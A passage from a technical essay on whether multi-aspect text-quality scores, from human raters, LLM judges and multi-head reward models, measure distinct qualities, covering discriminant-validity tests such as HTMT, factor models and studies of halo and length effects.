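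In the invented example, each quality has two items, the head's score and the human rating. The four correlations between factuality and completeness are .80, .40, .38 and .35, which average .4825. The denominator is $\sqrt{.45 \times .50} = .474$, so the ratio is about 1.02 and the scores fail badly. But two of the correlations, .80 and .35, come from pairs of scores that share a method. If those two are excluded, the other two average .39, the ratio is about .82, and the scores pass.

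The simple model from the previous section, with quality variance $a^2$, method variance $b^2$ and unrelated methods, explains the difference. The correlations in the denominator are all between methods, so they contain only $a^2$. Half of those in the full numerator also contain $b^2$. The expected ratios are

$$\text{HTMT}_{\text{all}} = \rho_T + \frac{b^2}{2a^2}, \qquad \text{HTMT}_{\text{cross-method}} = \rho_T$$

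where $\rho_T$ is the correlation between the qualities. If all the items come from one method, as is usual, $b^2$ appears in the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio becomes $(a^2\rho_T + b^2)/(a^2 + b^2)$. That also overstates $\rho_T$, and a researcher with a single method has no way to find out by how much.

The .82 and the .50 from the human ratings both estimate how closely factuality and completeness are related. They differ because the cross-method ratio, which gives the .82, treats every disagreement between heads and annotators as error. It therefore describes only the part of each quality on which the heads and annotators agree. Any distinctions that the annotators reliably draw but the heads miss count towards the .50 but are excluded from the .82.

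HTMT also assumes that the items measure their quality about equally well. Rönkkö and Cho simulated qualities with three items each, whose correlations with their quality (loadings) were .9, .6 and .3. With 250 observations and a true correlation of .80 between the qualities, HTMT averaged .88. With 1,000 observations, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 45% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Rönkkö and Cho also point out that one of the earlier simulations favouring HTMT used cutoffs of .80 to .90 for it but tested the other methods only against a correlation of 1.

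*HTMT2* proposes a revised ratio that is less biased when loadings differ. It requires all the correlations to be positive, so researchers can't use it for some pairs of aspects, such as safety and helpfulness when the safest answers are refusals.

### The Fornell–Larcker criterion

Fornell and Larcker's rule of 1981 compares the correlation between two qualities with the quality of the items. Average variance extracted, or AVE, is the average squared loading of a quality's standardised items:

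$$\text{AVE}_F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i^2$$

Two scores pass if $\text{AVE}_F$ and $\text{AVE}_C$ are both larger than $\phi^2$, the squared correlation between the qualities after correction for error, so there is no fixed threshold.

AVE falls when items are noisy, but $\phi$ is already corrected for noise. In Rönkkö and Cho's first example, loadings of .72 give an AVE of .52, and two qualities that correlate .75 fail because $.75^2 = .56$ is higher than the AVE. In their second, loadings of .92 give an AVE of .85, and two qualities that correlate .91 pass because $.91^2 = .83$ is lower. The pair that is harder to tell apart is therefore the one that passes. In their simulations with loadings of .9, .6 and .3 and 1,000 observations, 98.8% of samples failed when the true correlation was only .70. Adding one noisy criterion to a factuality rubric could therefore turn a pass into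 a fail, even though factuality and completeness are as distinct as before.

In published work the criterion rarely detects a problem, mainly because researchers misapply it. Many compare AVE with the squared raw correlation, which is smaller than the squared correlation corrected for measurement error. Others take AVE from partial least squares, which overestimates the loadings, so they miss even the most serious overlaps. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used. Noisy items may also be the only reason for a failure.

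### Estimating the correlation between two factors

Confirmatory factor analysis estimates $\phi$ directly. The researcher specifies which items belong to which quality, and software finds the loadings and the correlation between the qualities that best reproduce the correlations among the items. The items could be scores from several separately trained copies of each reward model head, or a judge's scores on the rubric criteria for each aspect. The method allows items to have different loadings, so it averaged the correct .80 in the simulation where HTMT averaged .88.

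A common test fits the model twice, once with the factor correlation $\phi$ free and once with it fixed at 1. If fixing $\phi$ raises the chi-square misfit statistic by more than 3.84, the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the two factors are identical. Rönkkö and Cho found signs that researchers often set this test up wrongly. Most software fixes one loading per factor at 1 by default, and under that default, fixing the covariance between the factors at 1 does not fix their correlation at 1.

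Done correctly, the test is still too easy to pass. With enough data, a correlation of .98 is significantly below 1, and developers can score 100,000 responses at little cost. Rönkkö and Cho therefore recommend computing a 95% confidence interval for $\phi$ and classifying the pair by its upper limit:

| Upper limit of the interval | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below .80 | No evidence of a problem |
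| .80 to .90 | Marginal problem |
| .90 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

A rough calculation for the invented example treats the reliabilities as exactly known and the responses as independent. The heads' corrected correlation of .89 would then count as a marginal problem only with about 5,000 or more responses. With fewer, the interval's upper limit would exceed .90 and the problem would be moderate. For the human ratings, about 70 responses would be enough to bring the upper limit below .80.

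These classes assume that each item measures one quality, but HelpSteer's "correctness" ratings, for example, also cover completeness. When a third of one factor's items also measured the other factor and the model ignored this overlap, Rönkkö and Cho's estimates averaged .82 for a true correlation of .70. Estimates from a model that allowed for the overlap averaged .70. Two aspect scores may therefore look redundant because of a few badly chosen criteria, which are easier to fix than the whole score.

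A correlation can also mislead in other ways. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Their readings correlate about .45, although both measure temperature. Two factuality scores would behave similarly if one distinguished only among bad answers and the other only among good ones. Conversely, if every response in a sample comes from either a very strong or a very weak model, factuality and completeness will rise and fall together, and no analysis of that sample can separate them. Rönkkö and Cho recommend collecting different data.

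### Models with quality and method factors

If all the items come from one method, the $\phi$ in the previous test mixes the relation between the qualities with the effect of the method. A larger factor model can separate them by giving each method a factor of its own. In the most general version, the correlated traits–correlated methods model, the score for quality $q$ by method $m$ is

$$s_{qm} = \tau_{qm} + \lambda_{qm}T_q + \gamma_{qm}M_m + e_{qm}$$

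This is the simple model with a constant $\tau$ and separate weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for every score. The qualities may correlate with one another, as may the methods, but qualities may not correlate with methods. Researchers use the correlations between the $T$ factors to judge whether the qualities are distinct.

The model has too many unknowns for a study with few qualities and methods. Two qualities and two methods give 6 correlations, but the model has 10 unknowns: 8 loadings, a correlation between the qualities and a correlation between the methods. Adding either a third quality or a third method gives 15 correlations for 16 unknowns. Three of each give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, so *Analysis of Multitrait Multimethod Matrices* gives three qualities and three methods as the minimum.

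Even above the minimum, the model usually fails to give a proper solution. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted it to 255 matrices from a survey of 1,556 American schoolboys, with the survey's four waves as the methods, and to 180 simulated matrices. It gave a proper solution for 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. In the other cases, the estimation either did not converge or produced an impossible result, such as a negative variance.

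One reason is that a three-by-three design has only nine scores from which to estimate six factors, and each score depends on two of them. In the survey data, designs with seven traits and four methods usually worked and smaller ones usually did not, though larger samples also helped. Developers can easily collect more responses and add more aspects, but four distinct methods are hard to find. The model also assumes that each method has a single effect. In the simulations, it nearly always failed when a method affected two groups of traits separately, as might happen if a reward model favoured length in some aspects and a confident tone in others.

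The correlated uniqueness model is much more stable, with proper solutions for 99% and 96% of the same matrices. It has no method factors, and instead allows whatever is left of two scores from the same method, after accounting for quality, to correlate. The invented matrix is too small to determine all of this model's loadings, but it does determine the correlation between the qualities:

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{.40 \times .38}{.45 \times .50}} = .82$$

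This matches the cross-method HTMT because both assume that different methods have nothing in common. Any bias the methods share will count as quality. In Marsh and Bailey's simulations with moderately correlated methods, the trait loadings were slightly too high. Related judges could be much more alike than those methods were.

Another approach is to pick one method as the reference and give method factors only to the others. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, recommend this when methods are not random draws from a pool of similar ones. A reward model and an annotator are not interchangeable in the way that two annotators from the same pool are. If several human ratings of each quality serve as the reference, the quality factors are the reliable part of those ratings. The head's score then splits into a part that the ratings predict,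 a part specific to the head, and error.

Geiser and colleagues fitted several such models to simulated data on one trait measured by three methods. The reference-method model converged in over 99% of runs on data that matched it, while the model with a correlated factor for every method converged in only about 65%. The usual fit indices rarely showed that a model was wrong, so a good fit gives little reason to choose a model.

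The choice of reference determines what the results mean, as *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* notes in a study of parents' and teachers' ratings of children. In the invented example, factuality and completeness correlate .50 if the human ratings are the reference and .89 if the heads are. When the human ratings are the reference, any halo in them becomes part of the quality by definition. The correlated uniqueness model gives .82, so the same small table yields three defensible estimates. A reported factor correlation therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they accounted for method effects.

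### A general factor and what is left over

Developers may care less about the correlation between two aspects than about how much an aspect score adds to a general impression of the response. A bifactor model addresses this by dividing each item's score into a general part and a specific part:

$$s_i = \tau_i + g_i\,G + h_i\,S_k + e_i$$

The general factor $G$ affects every item, the specific factor $S_k$ affects only the items for aspect $k$, and all the factors are uncorrelated. With only two aspects, researchers need an extra assumption, such as equal loadings. If the loadings are equal, the invented heads' correlation of .80 is the general share of each score's variance. Their reliability is .90, so another .10 is specific to each head and the remaining .10 is error. For the human ratings, the shares are .35 general, .35 specific and .30 error. The annotators' factuality ratings are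 therefore noisier than the factuality head's scores, but their specific share is 3.5 times as large.

Specific factors often vanish when researchers fit these models to real data. Geiser and colleagues describe a quality-of-life study in which four of the five loadings on the mental health factor were not significant. The researchers dropped that factor, and the general quality-of-life factor became in effect a mental health factor. In a reward model with a verbosity head, the specific verbosity factor might vanish in the same way. The "general quality" factor would then be verbosity, and the results for every other aspect would describe what that aspect adds beyond verbosity.

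A strong specific factor doesn't prove that an aspect score is valid. A factuality head would have a clear specific factor if it were the only head that rewarded dates and citations whether or not they were correct.

### Naming a factor and finding a shared bias

A factor model cannot show what its factors represent. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, points out that the equations are the same for trait and method factors, apart from which scores load on them. He adds that method factors vary across the people tested, not across the methods. For a reward model, a method factor therefore varies across responses and represents some feature of them that the method reacts to, which could be length, tone or formatting. The researcher names the factor and needs evidence from outside the matrix that the name is right.

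Nor can these tests detect a bias that every method shares. Suppose that quality accounts for .30 of the variance in each score, that factuality and completeness truly correlate .50, and that the methods have nothing in common. The cross-method ratio is then $.15/.30 = .50$, as it should be. Now suppose that length, unrelated to either quality, accounts for another .30 of the variance in every score. The ratio rises to

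$$\frac{.15 + .30}{.30 + .30} = .75$$

and a researcher would conclude that the two qualities are closely related.

A bias that every method shares when scoring one quality is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. If length affects only the completeness scores, but does so under every method, the correlation between two completeness scores rises from .30 to .60, which looks like better convergent validity. The correlations between factuality and completeness stay at .15, so the ratio falls to $.15/\sqrt{.30 \times .60} = .35$, and the scores also look more distinct.

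The tests in this section cannot detect a constant error. Maul notes that a bias that shifts every score equally does not change the variance, and it doesn't change the correlations either. If a factuality score were one point too high for every response, its test results would be the same as without the error, but it would let false answers through at a fixed pass mark.

Using several methods protects against bias only if the methods are what Maul calls "differently flawed". To protect against length bias, at least one of the methods must not reward length, and the correlations among the scores cannot show whether any of them does this.

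## Do existing text-quality scores separate the qualities they name?

Some text-quality scores separate the qualities they name, but many do so poorly. Nearly all the evidence comes from human raters, automatic metrics and LLM judges. The separation tends to look worse when researchers compare whole systems than when they compare responses to the same prompt.

### Expert ratings of summaries

*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest published multitrait-multimethod analysis of text-quality scores. It reanalyses SummEval, a dataset in which 17 now-old systems summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (the facts match the article), fluency (the individual sentences are well written) and relevance (the summary picks out the important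 content).

Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a method and compared how the experts' ratings ranked the 17 systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of .60 therefore means agreement on 80% of pairs.

Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at .40 to .63 for fluency and .68 to .81 for the other three qualities. But each expert's ratings of coherence also correlated with their own ratings of relevance, at .71, .65 and .65, which is nearly as high as the agreement between experts about either quality. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the coherence and relevance ratings measured the same underlying characteristic.

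The matrix gives little support to halo in the individual experts as an explanation for the correlation between coherence and relevance. If each expert had a private general impression of each system, an expert's coherence ratings should correlate more strongly with their own relevance ratings than with another expert's. The average correlations are .67 within experts and .65 between them. Over all six pairs of qualities, they are .47 within and .49 between. Either the better systems wrote summaries that were both coherent and relevant, or all three experts confused the two qualities in the same way. The matrix can't distinguish these explanations because it can't reveal a bias that every method shares.

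The paper gives less attention to a problem with fluency. The first expert's fluency ratings correlated .74 and .72 with the other two experts' relevance ratings, but only .53 and .63 with their fluency ratings. Agreement about fluency therefore falls below Campbell and Fiske's baseline, the correlation between different qualities rated by different people. With only 17 systems, though, a difference of .10 reflects the order of about seven of the 136 pairs of systems, so none of these comparisons is precise.

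The picture changes when the units are single summaries. Xiao and colleagues fitted a factor model to the individual ratings, with one factor for each quality, and estimated these correlations:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | .51 | | |
| Fluency | .56 | .68 | |
| Relevance | .86 | .64 | .53 |

Coherence and relevance are still hard to tell apart. Their correlation of .86 falls in the range where researchers disagree about whether two measures are distinct. But fluency and relevance, which correlated strongly across systems, correlate only .53 across individual summaries. Systems that wrote fluent sentences also tended to choose the right content, but individual summaries often had one quality without the other.

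The model fitted the data very well, which supports four factors but doesn't show that any two of them are very distinct. The model also had no factors for the experts, so if an expert's liking for a particular summary raised all four of that expert's ratings, it would have counted the effect as a correlation between qualities. This halo effect could be present without showing up in the matrix, because averaging over 100 articles cancels much of it.

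Xiao and colleagues recommend revisiting the definitions, then the instructions to annotators, then the choice of test texts. They also warn that the problem can spread to any metric trained or validated on these ratings.

### Automatic scores for the same summaries

The same study tested 16 types of automatic metric, including G-Eval, which prompts a language model to rate one named quality at a time. The table shows how four G-Eval scores from GPT-4 correlate with the experts' ratings, again across the 17 systems.

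| G-Eval score | Expert coherence | Expert consistency | Expert fluency | Expert relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .65 | .62 | .75 | .75 |
| Consistency | .46 | .72 | .47 | .65 |
| Fluency | .65 | .50 | .60 | .72 |
| Relevance | .60 | .63 | .71 | .76 |

If each score measured the quality it is named for, the highest correlation in its row would be in the column for that quality. This holds for consistency and, narrowly, for relevance. The coherence score correlates more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance than with their ratings of coherence, and the fluency score correlates most strongly with relevance. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, only the fluency score correlated most strongly with its own quality. In total, five of the eight G-Eval scores tracked another quality better than their own.

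The GPT-4 scores correlated .68 on average with expert ratings of the same quality, but they also correlated .63 with expert ratings of different qualities. A developer who checked only convergent validity could easily have missed this overlap.

Each judge also conflated a different pair of qualities. GPT-4's coherence and relevance scores correlated .90, against .69 for the experts' combined ratings. GPT-3.5's coherence and fluency scores correlated .87, against .46 for the experts. If the summaries alone caused these high correlations, both judges should have shown them for the same pairs. The difference suggests that the judges themselves contributed, so a developer can't learn which qualities a judge conflates by testing its predecessor.

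SummaQA, an older metric that tests how well a question-answering model can answer questions from the summary, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues prefer it as a measure of consistency, even though GPT-4's consistency score correlated slightly better with the experts' ratings. Their preference makes sense if the purpose is to diagnose a particular fault, because choosing the metric with the highest correlation would select GPT-4's less specific score.

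### Five criteria and one verdict

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied a more recent and more typical use of judges, the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. In this benchmark, a judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user queries with a baseline model's answers. The researchers had four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all well behind current models) compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. The judges gave all six ratings in one response, each on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

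Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that five nominally different criteria behave almost like one.

They also asked whether the overall verdict followed from the criteria, a property they call schematic adherence. To measure it, they regressed the overall verdict $o_i$ on the judge's own criterion scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{i5}$:

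$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

A more flexible version adds squares and products of the criterion scores, since a criterion's effect on the verdict may be nonlinear or depend on the other criteria. Schematic adherence is the larger $R^2$ of the two versions, and the remainder is the share of variance in verdicts that the criteria don't explain.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
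|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret these figures as judges failing to apply their own rubric. That may be right, but the judges also had instructions to consider how much each criterion should matter for the task. A judge could follow its criteria perfectly while deciding half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone. If correctness and style were unrelated and varied equally, a single regression over all the questions would give each a weight of one half and leave 50% of the variance unexplained.

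Some of the DeepSeek result may also be an artefact of how ratings were extracted from the judges' responses. When the researchers could not extract a rating, they recorded a tie. This happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's ratings, depending on the setting, and for a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety ratings in one setting. It happened for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings, so that model's 26% is the most trustworthy number in the table.

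A judge can show high schematic adherence even when its criteria are not distinct. If it copied its overall impression into all five criteria, they would predict the verdict perfectly. The same paper's "psychometric validity" index has a related weakness. It averages internal consistency with two measures of distinctness, one of them the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, so a judge with a very consistent halo effect scores higher for that consistency.

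In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) later treated the unexplained part of the verdict as a bias. Their procedure compresses a judge's scores and adds a calibrated amount of noise, so that a bias of the measured size will rarely move the published scores by more than a set amount. The adjusted scores kept a 61% to 99% correlation with the original rankings across judges and types of bias. The procedure may stop people from trusting small differences between scores, but it does not separate correctness from style, and it penalises a judge that sensibly changes its weights from task to task.

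### Why correlations between systems run so high

The correlation above .93 is apparently between rankings of models, while the regression uses single verdicts, which probably explains why the two results seem to conflict. If single ratings of correctness, completeness and style correlated that highly, almost any mixture of them would give the same verdict, and it would be odd for the criteria to explain so little of that verdict.

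The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M will lose on nearly every criterion even if the judge shows no halo effect.

Averaging ratings over many questions can make a judge appear unable to tell two criteria apart on a leaderboard, even if it often does so on single questions. Suppose that differences between models account for 20% of the variance in single ratings, that the models' true averages on the two criteria correlate .95, and that the remaining variation, from one question to the next, correlates only .40. Single ratings then correlate $.2 \times .95 + .8 \times .40 = .51$. Averaging over 500 questions removes nearly all of the question-to-question variation, so the correlation between the models' averages rises to about .95.

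After conversion to Elo-style ratings, which summarise how often each model wins, the criteria explained even more of the variance (99.8%). Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides real uncertainty, which is plausible. But if the regression had one data point per model, overfitting could also explain the figure. The flexible version has 21 coefficients, and each setting had about a dozen models, so it would have fitted perfectly whatever scores the judges gave.

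Part of the correlation came from the instructions. According to the judge prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Its definition of correctness also included following the user's instructions on style and formatting. A judge that followed this prompt would produce correlated scores, and the fault would lie in the rubric. The equivalent problem for a reward model is overlapping definitions in the annotation guidelines.

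### Separating halo from qualities that occur together

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered study of 2,377 essays, tried to distinguish halo effects from real relationships between qualities by first predicting what each score should be.

In its main dataset, judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The study fitted a model in which the expected score depends on the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. It then took the standardised residual, which is how far a score lies above or below its expected value:

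$$z_{njd} = \frac{x_{njd} - E_{njd}}{\mathrm{SD}_{njd}}$$

for essay $n$, judge $j$ and competency $d$. Residual halo is the correlation between a judge's residuals for two competencies, averaged over all ten pairs. Suppose a judge gives an essay a higher grammar score than the model expects. If the same judge also tends to give such essays unexpectedly high scores for argument, the residuals correlate.

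The judges' raw scores for different competencies correlated .48 to .79. Much of this correlation disappeared once the model allowed for differences in essay quality, but a substantial part remained, with an average residual halo of .264.

Whether the judges' residual halo of .264 is high depends on the comparison. The preregistered comparison was with trained human raters, whose residual halo averaged .148. The judges exceeded that by .116, just over the margin of .10 set in advance. But the humans had scored English essays on different traits. After the original result was known, the study therefore collected the judges' trait scores for the same English essays and fitted one model to judges and humans together. In this comparison, the judges showed less halo than the humans. On one set of essays, the judges' median was .19 and the two human raters had .36 and .47. On the other set, the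 judges' median was .37 and the humans had .53 and .59.

The humans' own halo figures had roughly doubled or more when the model included the judges. This may be because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and with eleven judges and two humans, "quality" mostly means what the judges agree on. If the humans see general merit in an essay that the judges' scores don't reflect, all the humans' scores for it will be higher than the model predicts, and the model will count this as halo.

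Residual halo therefore measures only the general impressions that a rater does not share with the other raters. An impression they all share, such as a liking for long essays, becomes part of the estimate of essay quality, so it does not appear in the residuals. The figure can also be too high, because some essays really are better on two related competencies, such as grammar and vocabulary, than their overall quality would predict. So the .264 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much general impressions affect the scores.

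The study's most informative result on halo comes from an experiment in which six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again, this time with a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six judges. The essays had not changed, so the drop must have come from the way the judges produced the scores. When a language model writes five scores in a row, its input for each later score includes the earlier ones, and it may simply give similar scores.

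This part of the study was small and exploratory. Lower halo also doesn't necessarily mean better measurement, since adding random noise to every score would lower the correlation between residuals too. A firmer test would check whether the separate scores agree better with human scores for the same competency. Still, making five calls instead of one is an inexpensive precaution for anyone who labels data with a judge.

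Feuer and colleagues tried something similar on Arena-Hard Auto by having judges rate correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The absolute scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The two findings are compatible because separate calls can change the score profile of a single response without changing which models are better overall. A training signal depends on the scores of individual responses.

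### Correlated criteria that still disagree

Even strongly correlated criteria may be worth keeping if they give different scores to the responses that matter most. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had human experts grade 210 reports that three AI research agents wrote for management consulting tasks. One former consultant scored each report from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution precision and format. About 15 pass-or-fail checks per task supplemented these scores.

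Correlations between the criteria ranged from .45 (data integrity and format) to .74 (data integrity and execution precision) and averaged .60. Asthana and colleagues suggest that two or three factors underlie the five criteria, but they did not run a factor analysis, and the published correlations look closer to one factor. The first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, accounts for about 68% of it. The second accounts for only 13% and contrasts data integrity and execution with relevance and format, which is roughly substance against presentation.

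Some of the correlation between criteria plainly comes from reports that failed completely, not from halo. Seven reports by one agent, o3-deep-research, received at least one zero, and the agent received exactly seven zeros on every criterion, so those seven reports must have scored zero on everything. A report that fails completely is bad in every respect, and a few such reports raise all the correlations at once. To find out whether two criteria can be told apart, a developer should recompute the correlations without them.

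Asthana and colleagues tested whether each criterion mattered by looking at which ones blocked acceptance. A report was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks, had no zeros and averaged at least 2.5. Of the 59 reports that passed enough checks, 29 were acceptable and 12 had exactly one criterion below 2. That criterion was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. It was never analytical rigor or relevance. So even the two most strongly correlated criteria differed in some nearly acceptable reports, with one scoring below 2 and the other not.

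Asthana and colleagues take this as evidence that each criterion contributes to the decision. Each criterion largely has to, because the decision is computed from the criteria. They also say that the 12 reports would have been accepted without the criteria of execution precision, data integrity and format. This doesn't follow, because a report with one score of 1 and four scores of 2 would still have averaged too low after the 1 was removed. Some of the isolated low scores may also be errors, since only one expert graded each report and a second checked the grades instead of scoring independently. The result does show that scores correlated at .74 can still disagree in ways that could change a decision. Independent second ratings would be needed to find out how many of these disagreements are real.

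### One quality behind a rubric

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, come closer to the setting in which developers train policies. They worked with rubrics that are specific to each prompt and had GPT-5.5 decide whether each response met each criterion. Instead of adding up points, they assumed that every response has a single quality $z$ and that the probability of meeting criterion $j$ is

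$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. The reward is the value of $z$ that best accounts for the response's whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior that favours average quality.

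This model comes from educational testing and assumes that once $z$ is known, one verdict gives no further information about another. To test this, Yazdani and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of verdicts, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The fitted quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of it, depending on the dataset. The remainder was concentrated in criteria with similar wording. Among the most similarly worded pairs, the share with leftover dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance, while among the least similar it was within 0.7 points of chance.

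The percentage describes the dependence between criteria, which was fairly weak, so it does not show that a rubric measures only one thing. Yazdani and colleagues also tried to predict each verdict from all the others. Given one response that met a criterion and one that did not, the prediction ranked them correctly about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Repeated verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, and about 89% on criteria that responses sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so noise in the judging is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 66% and perfect prediction. Most of what decided a verdict was apparently specific to the criterion.

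Another of their tests suggests the same. They split each rubric at random into two halves and ranked a policy's responses to the same prompt by each half. With ordinary rubric points, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only .12 to .27. Halves of a rubric are short and often produce ties, which lowers the correlation, but it is still far below the .93 on Arena-Hard Auto. Responses by one policy to one prompt are much more alike than the outputs of OPT-125M and GPT-4, so differences in general quality are less likely to dominate the scores.

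Criteria such as "Mentions the maximum dose" are facts to check rather than aspects in the usual sense, and we wouldn't expect them to overlap much. The single fitted quality also has no name, so we can't tell from the model whether it is real merit, halo in GPT-5.5 or both. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics whose criteria all point towards one target, and they suggest using several quality dimensions for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. Using the fitted quality as a reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over weighted points for their main policy, but a training gain from one number is not evidence for or against the validity of separate aspect scores.

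Developers can find some redundant criteria before scoring anything. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's idea to the text of the criteria in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They tested whether a rubric's criteria fit the task better than decoys, such as generic statements about quality or criteria from a neighbouring field. They also damaged good rubrics in eight known ways, and a measure of overlap in wording responded only when they had inserted redundant criteria. A check of this kind could catch the similarly worded pairs that Yazdani and colleagues found, but not a judge that treats two clearly different criteria as the same.

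Scores can also overlap because they are computed from the same data. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) defined six dimensions of reasoning quality and correlated them across 28 combinations of model and dataset. The measures computed from final answers correlated strongly with one another and formed one group, while those computed from the text of the reasoning formed another. The paper calls this result only indicative because the 28 observations reuse seven models and four datasets. Still, method variance would produce this grouping by source, and a developer could create the same problem by computing "correctness" and "reliability" from the same answer key.

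### The missing study of reward models

A limited literature search found no multitrait-multimethod study of trained aspect reward models, though one may exist. Among the closest studies, Contreras's matrix covers language models' descriptions of themselves. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* tests reward models with a psychological profile of the user in the prompt, but its matrix covers only the profiling tools. The most direct evidence about trained heads is still the test of Nemotron's correctness score in *RM-Bench*, which covers one model and has no second method for scoring each quality.

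Testing whether multi-head reward models separate the qualities they name would not be hard. SummEval has 17 summaries of each article, which gives 136 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and three experts rated every summary on four qualities. A study could score these summaries with several reward models and compare each head's scores with the experts' ratings within each article. The main obstacles are that few reward models have heads for SummEval's four qualities, and that its old summaries vary far more in fluency than a current policy's responses would.

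For now, the evidence from judges and human raters is most useful as a warning about labels. Reward model heads learn from ratings, so if raters don't separate coherence from relevance, heads that predict their ratings accurately won't either. If the labels come from a judge that scored every quality in one call, they probably contain some halo effect that scoring each quality in a separate call would have avoided.

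The sizes of the correlations carry over to trained reward models much less well. A judge can read a criterion's definition every time it gives a score, whereas a head has only what it learned in training. The heads of one model also produce their scores at the same time, so no head can adjust its score to match one already written. Scoring criteria in separate calls halved the halo in judges' scores, but that change therefore has no direct counterpart in a trained model. Sharing a backbone could make the overlap between scores larger or smaller than it is for a judge.

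Heads can also correlate more strongly than their labels even when nothing is wrong with the training. A head learns to predict the average rating for similar texts, so much of the random error in individual ratings averages out. Suppose the labels for two qualities correlate at .45, each with a reliability of .60 and with unrelated errors. Two heads that learned everything predictable in those labels would correlate at $.45/.60 = .75$. A developer who compared .75 with .45 might wrongly attribute a halo effect to the model. The right comparison is with the labels' correlation corrected for unreliability.

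The same logic would apply to halo in the labels. If one annotator liked a response for reasons that don't show in the text, the effect would mostly average out over thousands of examples. But if annotators regularly rated longer or more confident-sounding responses higher on every quality, the heads would learn to do the same, because length and tone do show in the text.

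## Why do the scores of a multi-objective reward model follow length?

Aspect scores can easily all follow length, because length is visible in every response and raters often react to it whatever quality they are rating. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named outputs. Its developers wanted people to be able to see why a response had scored well, for example that 60% of its reward came from its length. They found that most of the outputs were highly correlated with the one for verbosity, and tried to correct this.

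Newer models outperform ArmoRM, but researchers still treat its outputs as separate qualities. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on some of these outputs and tested them on five, three of which were not used in training. If all five scores rise with length, a policy could improve on the three unseen ones just by writing longer answers.

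### One backbone, nineteen outputs

Wang and colleagues froze the backbone of a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained on overall preference and fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Five outputs predict the human ratings in HelpSteer, five predict GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset, and five predict an LLM judge's ratings of code. The other four cover safety and general quality.

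Only the linear layer was new, so each output is a weighted sum of the same internal features, $r_k = \mathbf{w}_k^\top f(x,y)$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those features across responses, two outputs correlate at

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_j, r_k) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_j^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_k}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_j^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_j)(\mathbf{w}_k^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_k)}}$$

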